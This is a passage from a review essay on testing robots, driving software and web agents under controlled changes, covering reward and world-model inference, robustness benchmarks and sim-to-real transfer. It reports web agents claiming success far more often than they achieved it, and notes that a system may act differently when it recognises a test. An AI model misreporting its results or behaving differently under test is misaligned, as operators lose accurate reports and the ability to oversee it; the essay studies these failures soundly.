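Amin and Singh call unlimited control over the environment unrealistic. They also studied a tester who can only add or remove walls in a maze of 100 squares, where one square is worth 10, five are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. After watching the agent in a single maze, even the best method they tried misjudged the value of at least one square by more than 5. They got better estimates by choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. A tester who can move some of the shelves in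 a warehouse is in a similar position and could use the same strategy.

### Recovering a causal model from decisions

A second approach starts from the agent's goals and infers what it has learned about its environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent that decides well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. A causal model describes which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities, so the agent can use it to predict the effects of an intervention.

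The proof uses the points at which the agent's best decision changes. In an invented example, a robot must either cross a road or wait, and it can't see whether the road is icy. Crossing is worth 1 on a dry road and −3 on an icy one, and waiting is worth 0. If the chance of ice is $P$, crossing is worth $(1-P) - 3P = 1 - 4P$ on average, so the robot should cross if $P$ is below 25%.

The tester now ices the road deliberately on a share $q$ of days and tells the robot what $q$ is. If the natural chance of ice is $p$, the total chance becomes

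$$P = q + (1-q)\,p$$

The tester raises $q$ until the robot switches from crossing to waiting. If it switches at $q = 1/6$, then $0.25 = 1/6 + (5/6)\,p$, so $p = 0.1$. The robot therefore decides as if the natural chance of ice is 10%, and the tester has found this without inspecting its software. With more variables, the tester can use many such switching points to work out both the probabilities and the arrows between the variables.

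The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Richens and Everitt measure its shortfall as regret, the average difference in value between the best decision and the one it made. If the natural chance of ice is 10% and the robot's regret is at most 0.1, it may switch anywhere between $q = 13.9\%$ and $q = 19.4\%$, so the tester's estimate of $p$ would lie between 6.9% and 12.9%. Richens and Everitt prove that, for small regret, the worst-case error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret. In simulations of 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables each, they also found that errors were larger when regret was larger.

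The tester has to know what the agent values. If crossing on ice is actually worth −7 to the robot and the natural chance of ice is 10%, the robot will switch when $q$ reaches only 2.8%. A tester who assumes −3 will conclude that the robot puts the natural chance of ice at 23%. The tester can't tell from the switching point alone whether the robot overestimates the chance of ice or has more to lose from crossing on it.

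The agent's decision also must not affect the variables that determine its reward. This excludes most of what a moving robot does, since its movements change what happens next. Richens and Everitt expect their result to extend to such cases, but they don't prove it. They also assume that the agent knows what has changed. This assumption makes the theorem more widely applicable, because an agent that can cope with a change without being told about it could also cope if told.

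The hardest premise to meet is that the agent does well under every mixture of "local" interventions on every relevant variable in the environment. A local intervention sets or shifts a variable without reference to the others. No tester can run every mixture. Even if the premise holds, the conclusion is only that the agent's policy, its complete rule for choosing actions, contains the same information as a causal model. The robot's memory does not need to contain a diagram with an arrow from ice to accidents.

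### Extracting a world model from a general agent

*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that an agent that pursues goals over several steps must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment if it has limited regret on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals. The paper also proves that a tester can extract this model from the agent's policy and goals.

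A tester can vary a system's goal to learn what it predicts. In another invented example, a gate opens on 70% of pushes. The tester tells a robot to stand on one of two marks and then push the gate ten times. The robot succeeds on the left mark if the gate opens more than $k$ times, and on the right mark if it opens $k$ times or fewer. A robot that predicts the gate well will choose left for $k = 6$ and right for $k = 7$. From this switch alone, the tester can calculate that the robot's choices reflect a chance of opening between about 65% and 74%. More pushes would narrow the range.

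The three theoretical approaches hold different things fixed.

| Approach | What the tester must know | What the tester can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh | The environment and the agent's policy | The reward function |
| Richens and Everitt | The reward and the agent's decisions under known changes | A causal model |
| *General agents contain world models* | The agent's policy and goals | A predictive world model |

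So a tester who knows neither a robot's goal nor what it has learned can't simply combine these methods. A robot may avoid a wet alley because it predicts that it will slip, or because it has a penalty for getting wet. Engineers often know the intended goal, but CoinRun shows that the trained agent may pursue a different one.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to outcomes or choices that involve chance, which brings it closer to real robots. However, *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy can count as containing a world model implicitly. A tester may therefore be able to extract good predictions from a policy without finding any component that an engineer could inspect or repair.

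### What happens when the system is brittle

Both results about world models require near-competent behaviour across many conditions. The invented delivery robot that coped with dimming up to 40% and mostly failed at 50% does not meet that premise. Nor do the command-line agents that often failed once researchers removed something they had relied on. The theorems therefore give no grounds for concluding that these systems have an accurate world model, though they don't show that a world model is absent.

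Applying either theorem is also circular in practice. To apply it with confidence, the tester has to know that the system performs well under all the relevant changes, and a tester who knew that would already have done most of the testing.

The methods can still be useful within a limited range of conditions. Richens and Everitt expect that a tester could recover part of the causal model from an agent that is robust to fewer changes. In the ice example, a tester might trust the 10% estimate for streets and weather where the robot has performed well. But on a dark street where its camera fails, the robot may stop regardless of the chance of ice, so an estimate calculated from that stop would be meaningless.

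A tester can check for this by using the recovered value to predict a new decision. The tester could reprogramme the robot so that the penalty for crossing on ice is 7 instead of 3. If the robot's decisions reflect a 10% chance of ice, it should then switch at $q = 2.8\%$. If it still switches at 16.7%, the earlier calculation fitted one decision but doesn't describe how the robot makes others.

### Predicting decisions without knowing the mechanism

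Porter and colleagues, US defence researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, similarly argue that testers must "obtain, verify, and validate" models of what causes a system's decisions. Without such a model, a tester has no basis for judging how the system would decide in scenarios that nobody has run.

The procedure begins with the system's design. If engineers built the system from modules that exchange readable information, the tester can often follow that information to get a first model of how the system decides. With an opaque neural network, the tester has to vary the inputs and map how the outputs respond. The tester then asks experts or uses simple simulations to judge whether this way of deciding could work in the field. For example, experts can tell without an expensive trial that a car will fail on a gravel track if it finds the edge of the road only by its painted line.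 If the model passes, the tester uses it to predict behaviour in simulation and then in live tests, and revises it when the predictions fail.

Porter and colleagues therefore care more about unpredicted behaviour than about bad behaviour. If a robot performs unexpectedly well in fog, the tester's model is wrong, and its predictions for other conditions may be wrong too. A robot that predictably stops in fog causes less trouble, because its operators can plan around it. Porter and colleagues also advise against doing many runs in the middle of a system's normal range, and see little value in tests that can't distinguish between two competing models. They write that testing "cannot prove, only falsify". A failed prediction needs checking before it counts against the model, since a broken sensor could have caused it.

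The paper acknowledges a difficulty with this plan for robots that act in the physical world. The tester needs a simulation that includes everything the robot responds to, but a tester examining an opaque system doesn't yet know what that is. The paper suggests alternating between simulation and live tests, using simulation to justify limited live tests and the live results to correct the simulation.

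A sceptic can reply that none of this requires the model to describe what happens inside the system. Porter and colleagues concede that models "do not have to be completely true to be useful". The description "It keeps moving right" predicted what the CoinRun agent did at the permeable wall in all 114 cases, without describing the network's layers. A model that predicts well in rain is probably enough for an operator deciding whether to send a robot out in rain.

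I would not extend that to conditions beyond the tests, where two models that agreed so far can disagree completely.

Suppose a tester lowers only the height of the kerb and the car starts to drift off the road. This shows that the kerb's height affects the decision, but not how. A lower kerb also casts a smaller shadow, so the car may be measuring height with its lidar or detecting the shadow with its camera. The car would behave the same way in either case on sunny streets but differently under cloud, and each case calls for a different repair. To find out which it is, the tester could paint a dark strip along a flush edge. The car should stay on the road if it relies on the shadow and still drift off if it relies on height.

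## How robots and software agents respond to controlled changes

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups changed one feature of a test environment at a time and measured how much worse each system did over thousands of runs. Most tested robot arms in simulation or software agents that work through web pages, tools and files.

### Robot arms guided by images and instructions

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot. Researchers often compare these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, and by 2025 many models completed more than 90% of them. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) object that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only in the positions of the objects, and by too little for a person to notice. A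 model can therefore do well by repeating movements it has memorised.

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, changing seven factors one at a time. The table gives success rates for three models and the average drop for all ten.

| Factor changed | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | π0 | Average drop, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 97% | 95% | 94% | – |
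| Camera position | 60% | 17% | 16% | 62 points |
| Arm's starting pose | 37% | 44% | 7% | 60 points |
| Image noise | 77% | 51% | 79% | 40 points |
| Layout of objects | 77% | 72% | 70% | 30 points |
| Lighting | 86% | 68% | 80% | 30 points |
| Wording of the instruction | 82% | 73% | 61% | 25 points |
| Background textures | 92% | 93% | 79% | 23 points |

The researchers moved only the camera that views the scene from outside. OpenVLA-OFT normally has a second camera on the arm's wrist, which probably explains why it lost 37 points while the version without one lost 79. The wrist camera also seems to help when the lighting changes. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside view, three models still completed 43% to 67% of their tasks. With both views blacked out, success fell almost to zero.

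The camera could be twice as far away, or shifted around the scene within a cone of up to 75 degrees, though the paper calls its changes modest. A person steering the arm from the camera's image would also need a moment to adjust.

Of the two kinds of layout change, adding unfamiliar objects made little difference to five of the models, whereas moving the target object sharply reduced success. Zhou and colleagues found the reason by looking at individual runs, in which the arm reached for the place where the object had stood in training. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the gripper closed on empty air. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the object had moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's units, while the newer π0.5 managed up to about 0.4. π0.5 still completed 38% of one group of tasks with the objects moved, so the abstract's statement that performance "collapses to 0.0%"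 is too sweeping.

Fei and colleagues also applied changes to OpenVLA-OFT in pairs. If a new camera position alone leaves 60% of the baseline successes and image noise alone leaves 80%, the two together would leave 48% if their effects were independent. The measured success rates for pairs were consistently lower than independent effects would produce, so testing one factor at a time will tend to underestimate the loss when several conditions change together.

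### When indifference to wording is a bad sign

OpenVLA-OFT's score fell by only 16 points when the researchers rewrote its instructions in longer or less direct language. This could mean that the model can handle different wordings of the same instruction, or that it hardly uses the instruction.

Fei and colleagues gave a robot arm an empty instruction to test whether it relied on the wording. It did about as well as before on a group of tasks that involved picking up different objects, and much worse only on long tasks with several steps. They then kept the scene the same but named a different target, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. Zhou and colleagues got a similar result when they used strings of random letters as instructions, with the arm's movements nearly unchanged.

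A system should do the same thing when its instructions are reworded, so one that never reads them will pass a rewording test perfectly. Only a change of goal, which requires the system to do something else, can expose this weakness. It can arise in training in the same way as the CoinRun agent's. If a scene almost always comes with the same task, a network can ignore the instructions and still do well in training.

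The paper concludes that almost all the models ignore instructions, but its results don't fully support this. Rewording the instructions lowered scores by 25 points on average across the ten models, and by 50 for the original OpenVLA. Rewording would have had no effect if the models ignored the text entirely, so the text affects them somehow, even if they don't respond to its meaning.

### Newer tests and newer robot models

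In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) applied 22 changes at three strengths to seven models, including π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7, with 13,400 runs for each model. They added factors inside the robot, such as false readings of its own joints and delays before it carries out a command. The models' success rates ranged from 79% to 97% at baseline and averaged between 40% and 63% under the changes.

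Covering part of the camera image reduced success the most, to 33% of baseline on average. False readings of the gripper's position reduced it to 39%, delayed commands to 48%, and extra objects on the table to 78%.

Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT to 0.5% of its baseline success and AVA-VLA to 1.6%, while the other five models kept 60% to 73%. OpenVLA-OFT could do many tasks with no instruction, yet it failed almost completely when the correct instruction came with extra text. Nobody has established why. The longer text may be unlike anything in its training, and Chen and colleagues suggest examining formatting, attention and training coverage.

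When the researchers replaced the joint readings with zeros throughout a run, the success rates of three models fell to 7% of baseline or less, while four models did about as well as under milder versions of the change. Those four may work out the arm's position from the cameras, or may never have relied on the joint readings. As with changes to instructions, a model's lack of response to the change doesn't prove that it is skilled.

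Some losses in this study look odd because they appear at the mildest setting and don't grow as the change gets stronger. TBD-VLA kept about 68% of its baseline success whether the blur covered 5 pixels or 15, and five models lost roughly the same amount whether the instruction had one irrelevant clause or three. Something other than the change may have caused these losses, such as a difference in how the software handles altered runs. The researchers could check by sending unchanged images through the same software. Until then, the comparisons between models are more reliable than the size of the drops.

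Newer models have done much better on LIBERO-Plus. In 2025 the best of the original ten models completed 70% of the tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for its own model and 85.7% for π0.5. When the arm started in a new pose, the new model succeeded 96.2% of the time, while none of the original ten had reached 50%. *ΔWAM* also reports that new viewpoints and large rearrangements of the scene remain difficult.

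### Stop signs in fog, in rain and behind an ambulance

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested whether image-recognition software detects a stop sign in time. A simulated car approached the sign at 30 mph while they varied cloud, rain, fog, the sun's position and objects that partly hid the sign. Five general-purpose recognition networks, including YOLOv9 and RT-DETR, processed each image.

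The pass mark comes from a formula for stopping distance in metres:

$$\text{stopping distance} = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 f}$$

Here $s$ is the speed in km/h, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction of the road. At 30 mph (48.3 km/h), with a one-second reaction time and dry asphalt ($f = 0.75$), the car needs about 26 metres to stop. The networks passed if their average confidence in the stop sign reached 0.75 before the car came within that distance.

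The systems passed easily when the weather was clear and the sign was in full view. A set of 972 scenarios combined three levels of each weather factor with four degrees of obstruction. In these scenarios, fog and a low sun affected recognition more than the other weather factors. Another 1,056 scenarios used harsher weather and more obstructions.

The published examples suggest that obstruction can matter more than weather. When a parked ambulance hid part of the sign in clear weather, average confidence did not reach 0.75 until about 13.5 metres from the sign. With the same ambulance, heavy rain at night reduced this distance to about 12.5 metres, and cloud, rain, fog and darkness together reduced it to 11 or 12. The ambulance shortened the distance by at least 12 metres, and the weather by only one or two more. On the rainy night, confidence rose to 0.68, fell to 0.55 and then recovered,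 which could make a car start braking and then release the brakes.

The study uses the dry-road stopping distance in every scenario, including heavy rain. The car would need 51 metres to stop with the wet-road friction that the paper uses as an example ($f = 0.25$). Networks that recognised the sign at 30 metres in the rain would pass the test, even though the car would slide well past the sign.

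The pass mark can also be too strict. If four networks recognise the sign with a confidence of 0.9 and the fifth misses it, the average is 0.72 and the group fails, although a car using any of the first four would have recognised the sign.

No car acted on these images, so the results concern only perception. In Kim and colleagues' closed-loop test of Baidu Apollo, the car acted on what its software perceived, but each run changed both the car's route and the other vehicle's behaviour, so the test could not measure the drop in performance from each change separately. The driving evidence on how particular changes affect decisions is therefore weaker than the robot-arm evidence.

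### Web pages whose buttons work differently

For *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built ten websites with 149 tasks, such as filling in forms and filtering search results. They ran eight language models on each task in seven versions of the site. An agent's score is the share of checkpoints it passes, so it can earn credit without finishing the task.

| Version of the website | Average score |
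|---|---|
| Unchanged | 54.3% |
| Hidden or broken-up elements in the page's code | 49.8% |
| Page elements resized, rotated or moved | 45.8% |
| Actions fail at random 35% of the time | 46.1% |
| Pop-up windows interrupt the task | 43.0% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31.3% |
| Some buttons need a double click, with no notice | 26.2% |

(The eight models' individual scores on the unchanged sites average 53.9%, not 54.3%, which makes no difference to the pattern.)

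In the last version, a single click selected an item but didn't open it, much as in a desktop file manager. The agents mostly kept clicking once. The changed tasks were possible, since graduate students completed every task in every version, usually in 7 to 10 steps.

A limit of 100 steps per run may account for some of the drop. The agents averaged 62 steps on the unchanged sites and 91 on the sites with unannounced double clicks, so many runs must have reached or come close to the limit. An agent that would have worked out the new rule at step 120 gets the same score as one that never would.

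The written notice raised the average by only 5 points, even though it should have left the agents nothing to work out. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 10 points from it and GLM-4.6V gained almost none. Agents also reported success far more often than they achieved it, in the worst case 5.3 times as often. An operator relying on those reports would not learn that the website had changed.

### Faulty instructions, notes and tool descriptions

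In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered the information that agents receive in the user's message, the written procedures, the notes carried over from earlier work, or the descriptions of the tools. In each place they removed something, added something irrelevant, or made something false, which gives 12 kinds of change. Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two existing sets, APEX-Agents, which contains professional work in banking, consulting and law, and Toolathlon, which involves operating ordinary software.

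Every model did worse on both sets. The average score fell 22% on APEX-Agents, from 70.3 to 55.0, and 26% on Toolathlon, from 25.0 to 18.4.

The most damaging change differed between APEX-Agents and Toolathlon, at least for the five models with detailed results. On APEX-Agents, changes to the written procedures did the most harm, and irrelevant additions were the most harmful type of change, though several combinations of location and type were about equally bad. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's message did far more damage than any other change. The agent could still succeed by asking the user for the missing information, so the drop largely reflects a failure to ask. A developer of an agent that operates software would have worked on the wrong problem after testing only on APEX-Agents.

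Subtle errors can hurt an agent's performance more than obvious ones. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, making a tool's description false lowered the score by 21 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5 and adding a fake one by 4. Unlike a missing tool, a false description doesn't produce an error message. But each of these figures comes from about 20 runs, so the difference between 21 and 5 points amounts to about three tasks.

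Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a changed task after succeeding on the original. In 27 of them the agent never remarked that anything might be wrong, and in 13 its first error was to accept a false value and carry it forward. We can't infer from these runs how often the agent notices a problem, because the sample excludes runs where it noticed one and recovered, which count as successes.

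### Measuring reliability over repeated runs

Some of those 30 failures may have had nothing to do with the change. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time with or without the change, there is a 16% chance that it passes the original task and fails the changed one by luck. Xu and colleagues ran each version once, so they couldn't separate these cases from failures caused by the change.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran every task five times. They propose twelve measures in four groups: consistency between runs, robustness to changes, predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its results) and safety. Their measure of whether an agent keeps getting the same result is

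$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

where $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$ and $T$ is the number of tasks. A task with five successes or five failures scores 1, and a task with four successes out of five scores 0.36. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, so the measure is useful only next to the success rate.

To test robustness, the researchers made tool calls fail 20% of the time, changed the names and formats that tools use, and had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways. The robustness score is accuracy under a change divided by accuracy without it, capped at 1. They average consistency, predictability and robustness into an overall score, but report safety separately because an average would hide rare but severe failures.

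The 15 models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They attempted 165 research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks (the researchers left out 24 others that contained known errors). Most models kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or formats changed. Rewording made a large difference to some models, though less to the newest. Consistency was low throughout. Over two years, accuracy rose a lot, but overall reliability rose only slightly.

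Rabanser and colleagues concede that their format changes are only a small part of what can change in practice. That may explain why tool changes look harmless in their tests and harmful in *AgentPerturb*. A false tool description misleads the agent in a way that a renamed field does not, because the description is still true after the renaming.

Xu and colleagues tested the newest language models in any of these experiments, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, but stronger ones have come out since. In the web experiments, Bai and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so their 26% shouldn't be read as the figure for current web agents.

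### Changes of appearance and changes of meaning

The website results suggest that changes of meaning reduce performance more than changes of appearance, but the other experiments don't fit that pattern well. Moving a camera, which changes only the view, reduced the robot arms' performance more than any other factor did. Rewording, which keeps the meaning the same, affected the agents tested by Rabanser and colleagues more than broken tools did.

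Whether the old action still works seems to matter more. New lighting, a new background or clutter in a page's code doesn't change the right action, and these changes usually did limited damage. A new starting pose, a moved object or a button that needs a double click requires a different action, and success dropped much further. In the terms used earlier, these systems are more robust than adaptable. The moved camera is still an exception, and so is irrelevant information on APEX-Agents, which did a lot of harm even though the solution stayed the same.

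This comparison is rough because nobody has put the changes on a common scale. Bai and colleagues chose a 35% failure rate for actions, and a 5% rate would have made failed actions look nearly harmless. Scoring differs too, since a robot arm either completes its task or doesn't, while a web agent gets credit for checkpoints. The ranking of factors within one experiment is informative, but a 28-point drop for web agents and a 30-point drop for robot arms don't show that the two are similarly brittle.

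### Whether better systems lose less

If higher-scoring systems were also more robust, the systems with the best baselines should keep the largest share of their success. The published scores can be used to check this by computing the rank correlation between each system's baseline and the share it kept. A value of 1 means the two rankings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are reversed.

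| Test | Systems | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arms, LIBERO-Plus | 10 | 0.60 |
| Robot arms, LIBERO-MOR | 7 | 0.79 |
| Web agents, StressWeb | 8 | 0.07 |
| Professional tasks, APEX-Agents | 10 | −0.13 |
| Software tasks, Toolathlon | 10 | 0.77 |

Better systems kept more of their performance in three of the five tests, and the other two showed no clear relation. None of these values is precise, because there were so few systems and many of them were related. For example, several of the robot models in LIBERO-Plus are versions of the same network.

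In individual cases, the baseline score was an unreliable guide to performance after a change. UniVLA completed 95% of the original LIBERO tasks but 4% with the camera moved, while π0-fast fell from 86% to 66%. On APEX-Agents, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest baseline score, 88, but fell to 47, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 84 to 80.

Luck in the baseline also distorts the comparison. A model that does well by chance on 25 unchanged tasks will appear to lose more afterwards, because its luck doesn't repeat. GLM-5.2's relative loss of 56% on Toolathlon is measured from a baseline of 16%, or four successful tasks. Xu and colleagues also compared robustness with a separate index of general capability, which avoids this problem. More capable models tended to lose less on both sets, but the relation was weak and not statistically significant.

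### Training on varied environments

Fei and colleagues further trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes, which they generated with the same software as the test. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 56% to 93%, close to the baseline. The rate rose from 79% to 89% under image noise, but only from 22% to 30% with a new starting pose.

So even when training and test data come from the same source, training can nearly remove one weakness and barely reduce another. This may be because the same movement still works when only the camera has moved, so the network just has to connect more views with movements it already makes, while a new starting pose requires new movements. The 96% in *ΔWAM* shows that the weakness to new starting poses can be overcome, but that model may have had different training data, so its design may not be the reason.

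The benefit also depends on the base model. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tested its method, JAM, on two base models using 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. For Ovis-U1, the biggest gain came with moved cameras, where JAM solved 71 tasks that the original model failed and failed 9 that the original solved. For Wan, the corresponding numbers were 31 and 28, and the biggest gain came with changes to the robot's state.

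In *From Failures to Supervision*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing whether the benefit carries over to new situations. They trained a small language model to plan household tasks in simulation by choosing actions such as "navigate" and "grasp". A separate program disturbed the runs by moving objects, closing doors or making actions fail. The planner trained first on ordinary runs and then on successful recoveries from disturbances. The table shows how many disturbed test cases the planner completed.

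| Test cases | Before training | After ordinary runs | After disturbed runs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task, familiar scene | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Familiar task, new scene | 1 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| New task, familiar scene | 5 of 13 | 3 of 13 | 9 of 13 |
| New task, new scene | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Ordinary training didn't help with new tasks, but a second stage of training on disturbed runs did. The second stage made no difference for familiar tasks in new scenes. The numbers are small, but the planner seems to have learned some ways of recovering that carried over to tasks it had never practised. On the final test set, the planner completed 76% of cases, the same as the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 without this training.

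The same program produced the disturbances in training and in the test, so the test gave the planner new tasks and scenes but no new kind of disturbance. The best evidence on whether training helps with new kinds is still the experiment by Singh and colleagues, where training on generated changes also helped a small agent slightly on a second, harder set of tasks. Varied training helps beyond the exact situations it contains, but there is little evidence so far that it protects a system against kinds of change that were absent from training.

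## Whether test results hold outside the test

A delivery robot that stops for shadows in a test may not stop for them on a customer's street. The simulator may have drawn the shadows badly, or the robot may act differently when it recognises a test. The stop may also depend on something that stayed the same in every run, such as wet ground.

### From simulation to a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) repeated simulated driving scenarios on a closed track. The researchers used a Lincoln car running Baidu Apollo and a detailed digital copy of the test site. In each scenario, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian began to cross, hesitated in the road and then walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A run was unsafe if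 the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian.

About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe. The researchers chose seven scenarios to repeat on the track with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment, and each run then took 10 to 15 minutes.

| Result in simulation | Scenarios | Track runs | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
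| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe scenarios | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe by a wide margin | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The simulated result carried over in five of the eight runs predicted to be unsafe (62.5%) and in 93.3% of those predicted to be safe. If the simulation had no predictive value, there would be less than a 1% chance that at least five of the six runs that were actually unsafe would be among those eight. But eight runs give only a rough estimate, and the true share of unsafe results that carry over could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%.

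The 93.3% also leaves room for many missed failures, because safe results are so much more common than unsafe ones. If both shares applied to every simulated scenario, 1.25% of all track runs would be unsafe as predicted, and another 6.5% would be unsafe despite being safe in simulation. The true share of missed failures is probably much lower than 6.5%, since the researchers deliberately chose most of the safe scenarios from near the boundary. Still, a tester who repeats only the simulated failures on a track won't find out how many failures the simulation missed.

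The distances matched less well. In one scenario, the car stayed at least 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres in a track run. In another, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs. Some of this variation arose because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To remove that source of error, the researchers took the pedestrian's actual movements from four track runs and simulated each five times. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly.

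Fremont and colleagues also replayed the six unsafe track runs to find out what went wrong. They attributed four to planning, where Apollo kept switching between giving way and going first. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the sixth, Apollo's perception system lost track of the pedestrian dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. That collision and one of the planning failures came from the same scenario, so a single simulated run isn't enough to predict why the car will fail there. The tester would have to compare how often each cause occurs over many runs.

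### Ranking robots in video simulators

In 2025 and 2026, researchers also compared tests on real robots with tests in learned video simulators. Such a simulator is a neural network that takes the current camera images and the robot's next movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy, which is the network that controls the robot, chooses the next movements based on the generated images, and the cycle repeats. A person or another model then judges from the video whether the robot completed its task.

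A simulator can rank robots correctly and still be wrong about how often they succeed and why they fail. Suppose three robots succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of real trials, and the simulator predicts 50%, 40% and 30%. The ranking and the correlation are both perfect, but every predicted success rate is too low. The real robots might also fail by reaching for the wrong object, while the simulated ones reach for the right object and drop it. An engineer relying on the simulator would then try to improve the robots' grip instead of how they choose objects.

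There is good evidence that video simulations can rank policies correctly. Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, started simulated runs from the first images of real trials and generated 4,186 videos with eight policies. The scores correlated at 0.989 with the real leaderboard. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025), in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, also ranked eight policies accurately. An ordinary benchmark can be much less accurate. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports that nearly all the policies it tested scored between 90% and 95% on LIBERO, the set of simulated household tasks, yet they ranged from weak to strong on real robots.

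A high correlation between simulated and real results can overstate how well a simulator distinguishes between policies. *SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies that clear a table, with 36 or 37 matched starting positions for each. The correlation between simulated and real success was 0.98 for a task in the simulator's training data and 0.87 for a new version in which rubbish and cutlery swapped bins. But each policy contributed three scores, for following the instruction, lifting objects and placing them, and every policy did best at the first and worst at the last. Going by the paper's real success rates, a predictor that gave all the policies the same average score for each skill would have reached 0.79 on the familiar task and 0.74 on the new one, even though it couldn't tell the policies apart.

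Rankings also depend on which policies the researchers include. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a policy that reaches new situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator.

### Predicting failure rates and causes

Success rates from simulators match reality less well, and can be too low or too high. The Gemini Robotics Team's simulator predicted rates that were too low, while *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports simulated scores slightly higher than real ones. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes video models that showed the robot completing a task after its grasp had failed. Their success rates were off by 12.9 percentage points on average, compared with 7.1 for the paper's own model, though these errors were measured against a physics simulator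 rather than real trials. No single correction works for all video simulators, so a tester needs some real trials to calibrate each one.

Realistic video doesn't guarantee accurate test results. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that realism mattered less than whether the video kept following the robot's commands over a long run. The judge can also introduce errors. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot picks up the right object, which then vanishes from the video, and a judge who can answer only "success" or "failure" counts this as the robot's failure. Jeon and colleagues had their judge award points for progress instead.

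The Gemini Robotics Team came closest to testing whether the effects of environmental changes in simulation hold in the real world. They edited simulated scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle, then built matching real scenes. For their strongest policy, the simulator predicted that the toys would reduce performance the least and the unfamiliar object the most, and the real trials largely matched. The correlation of 0.86 is weak evidence by itself because it rests on so few kinds of change, but an engineer can use the order alone to decide which change to investigate first.

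Test results about causes and performance boundaries transfer poorly. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven video simulators with a physics simulator on two-armed robot tasks. The video simulator that best predicted differences in success rate between policies had a correlation of 0.60, but its correlation for the stage at which each policy failed was only 0.05. Repeating the physics simulation gave correlations of 0.94 for success rate and 0.90 for failure stage, so chance doesn't explain the gap. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed to grasp the small block in 66% of the physics simulator's runs and failed to place it in 16%. In one video simulator, these figures were 6% and 46%.

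The researchers also chose 60 pairs of similar scenarios whose success rates differed by at least 30 points. The video simulators understated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one pair, a policy's success rate at adjusting a bottle fell from 100% to 0% when the bottle was turned another 20 degrees. Only two of the seven video simulators predicted any fall, and both predicted a fall of 20 points.

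The video simulators may still have had sharp boundaries. A simulator that placed the bottle's boundary ten degrees beyond the tested pair would show no change within the pair. The Keyport trial of the underwater vehicle had the same problem, because the decisions that should have changed did change, but in the wrong places. A tester could tell a missing boundary from a shifted one by running the simulator over the whole range of angles.

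A simulator that reproduces a real robot's type of failure may not reveal the cause. Tseng and colleagues found that their simulator reproduced the type of failure seen on the real robot more often than three other simulators did. But the types were failing to follow the instruction, failing to lift the object and failing to place it, and a robot that fails to lift a cup may have misjudged the cup's position or gripped it badly.

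### Systems that recognise a test

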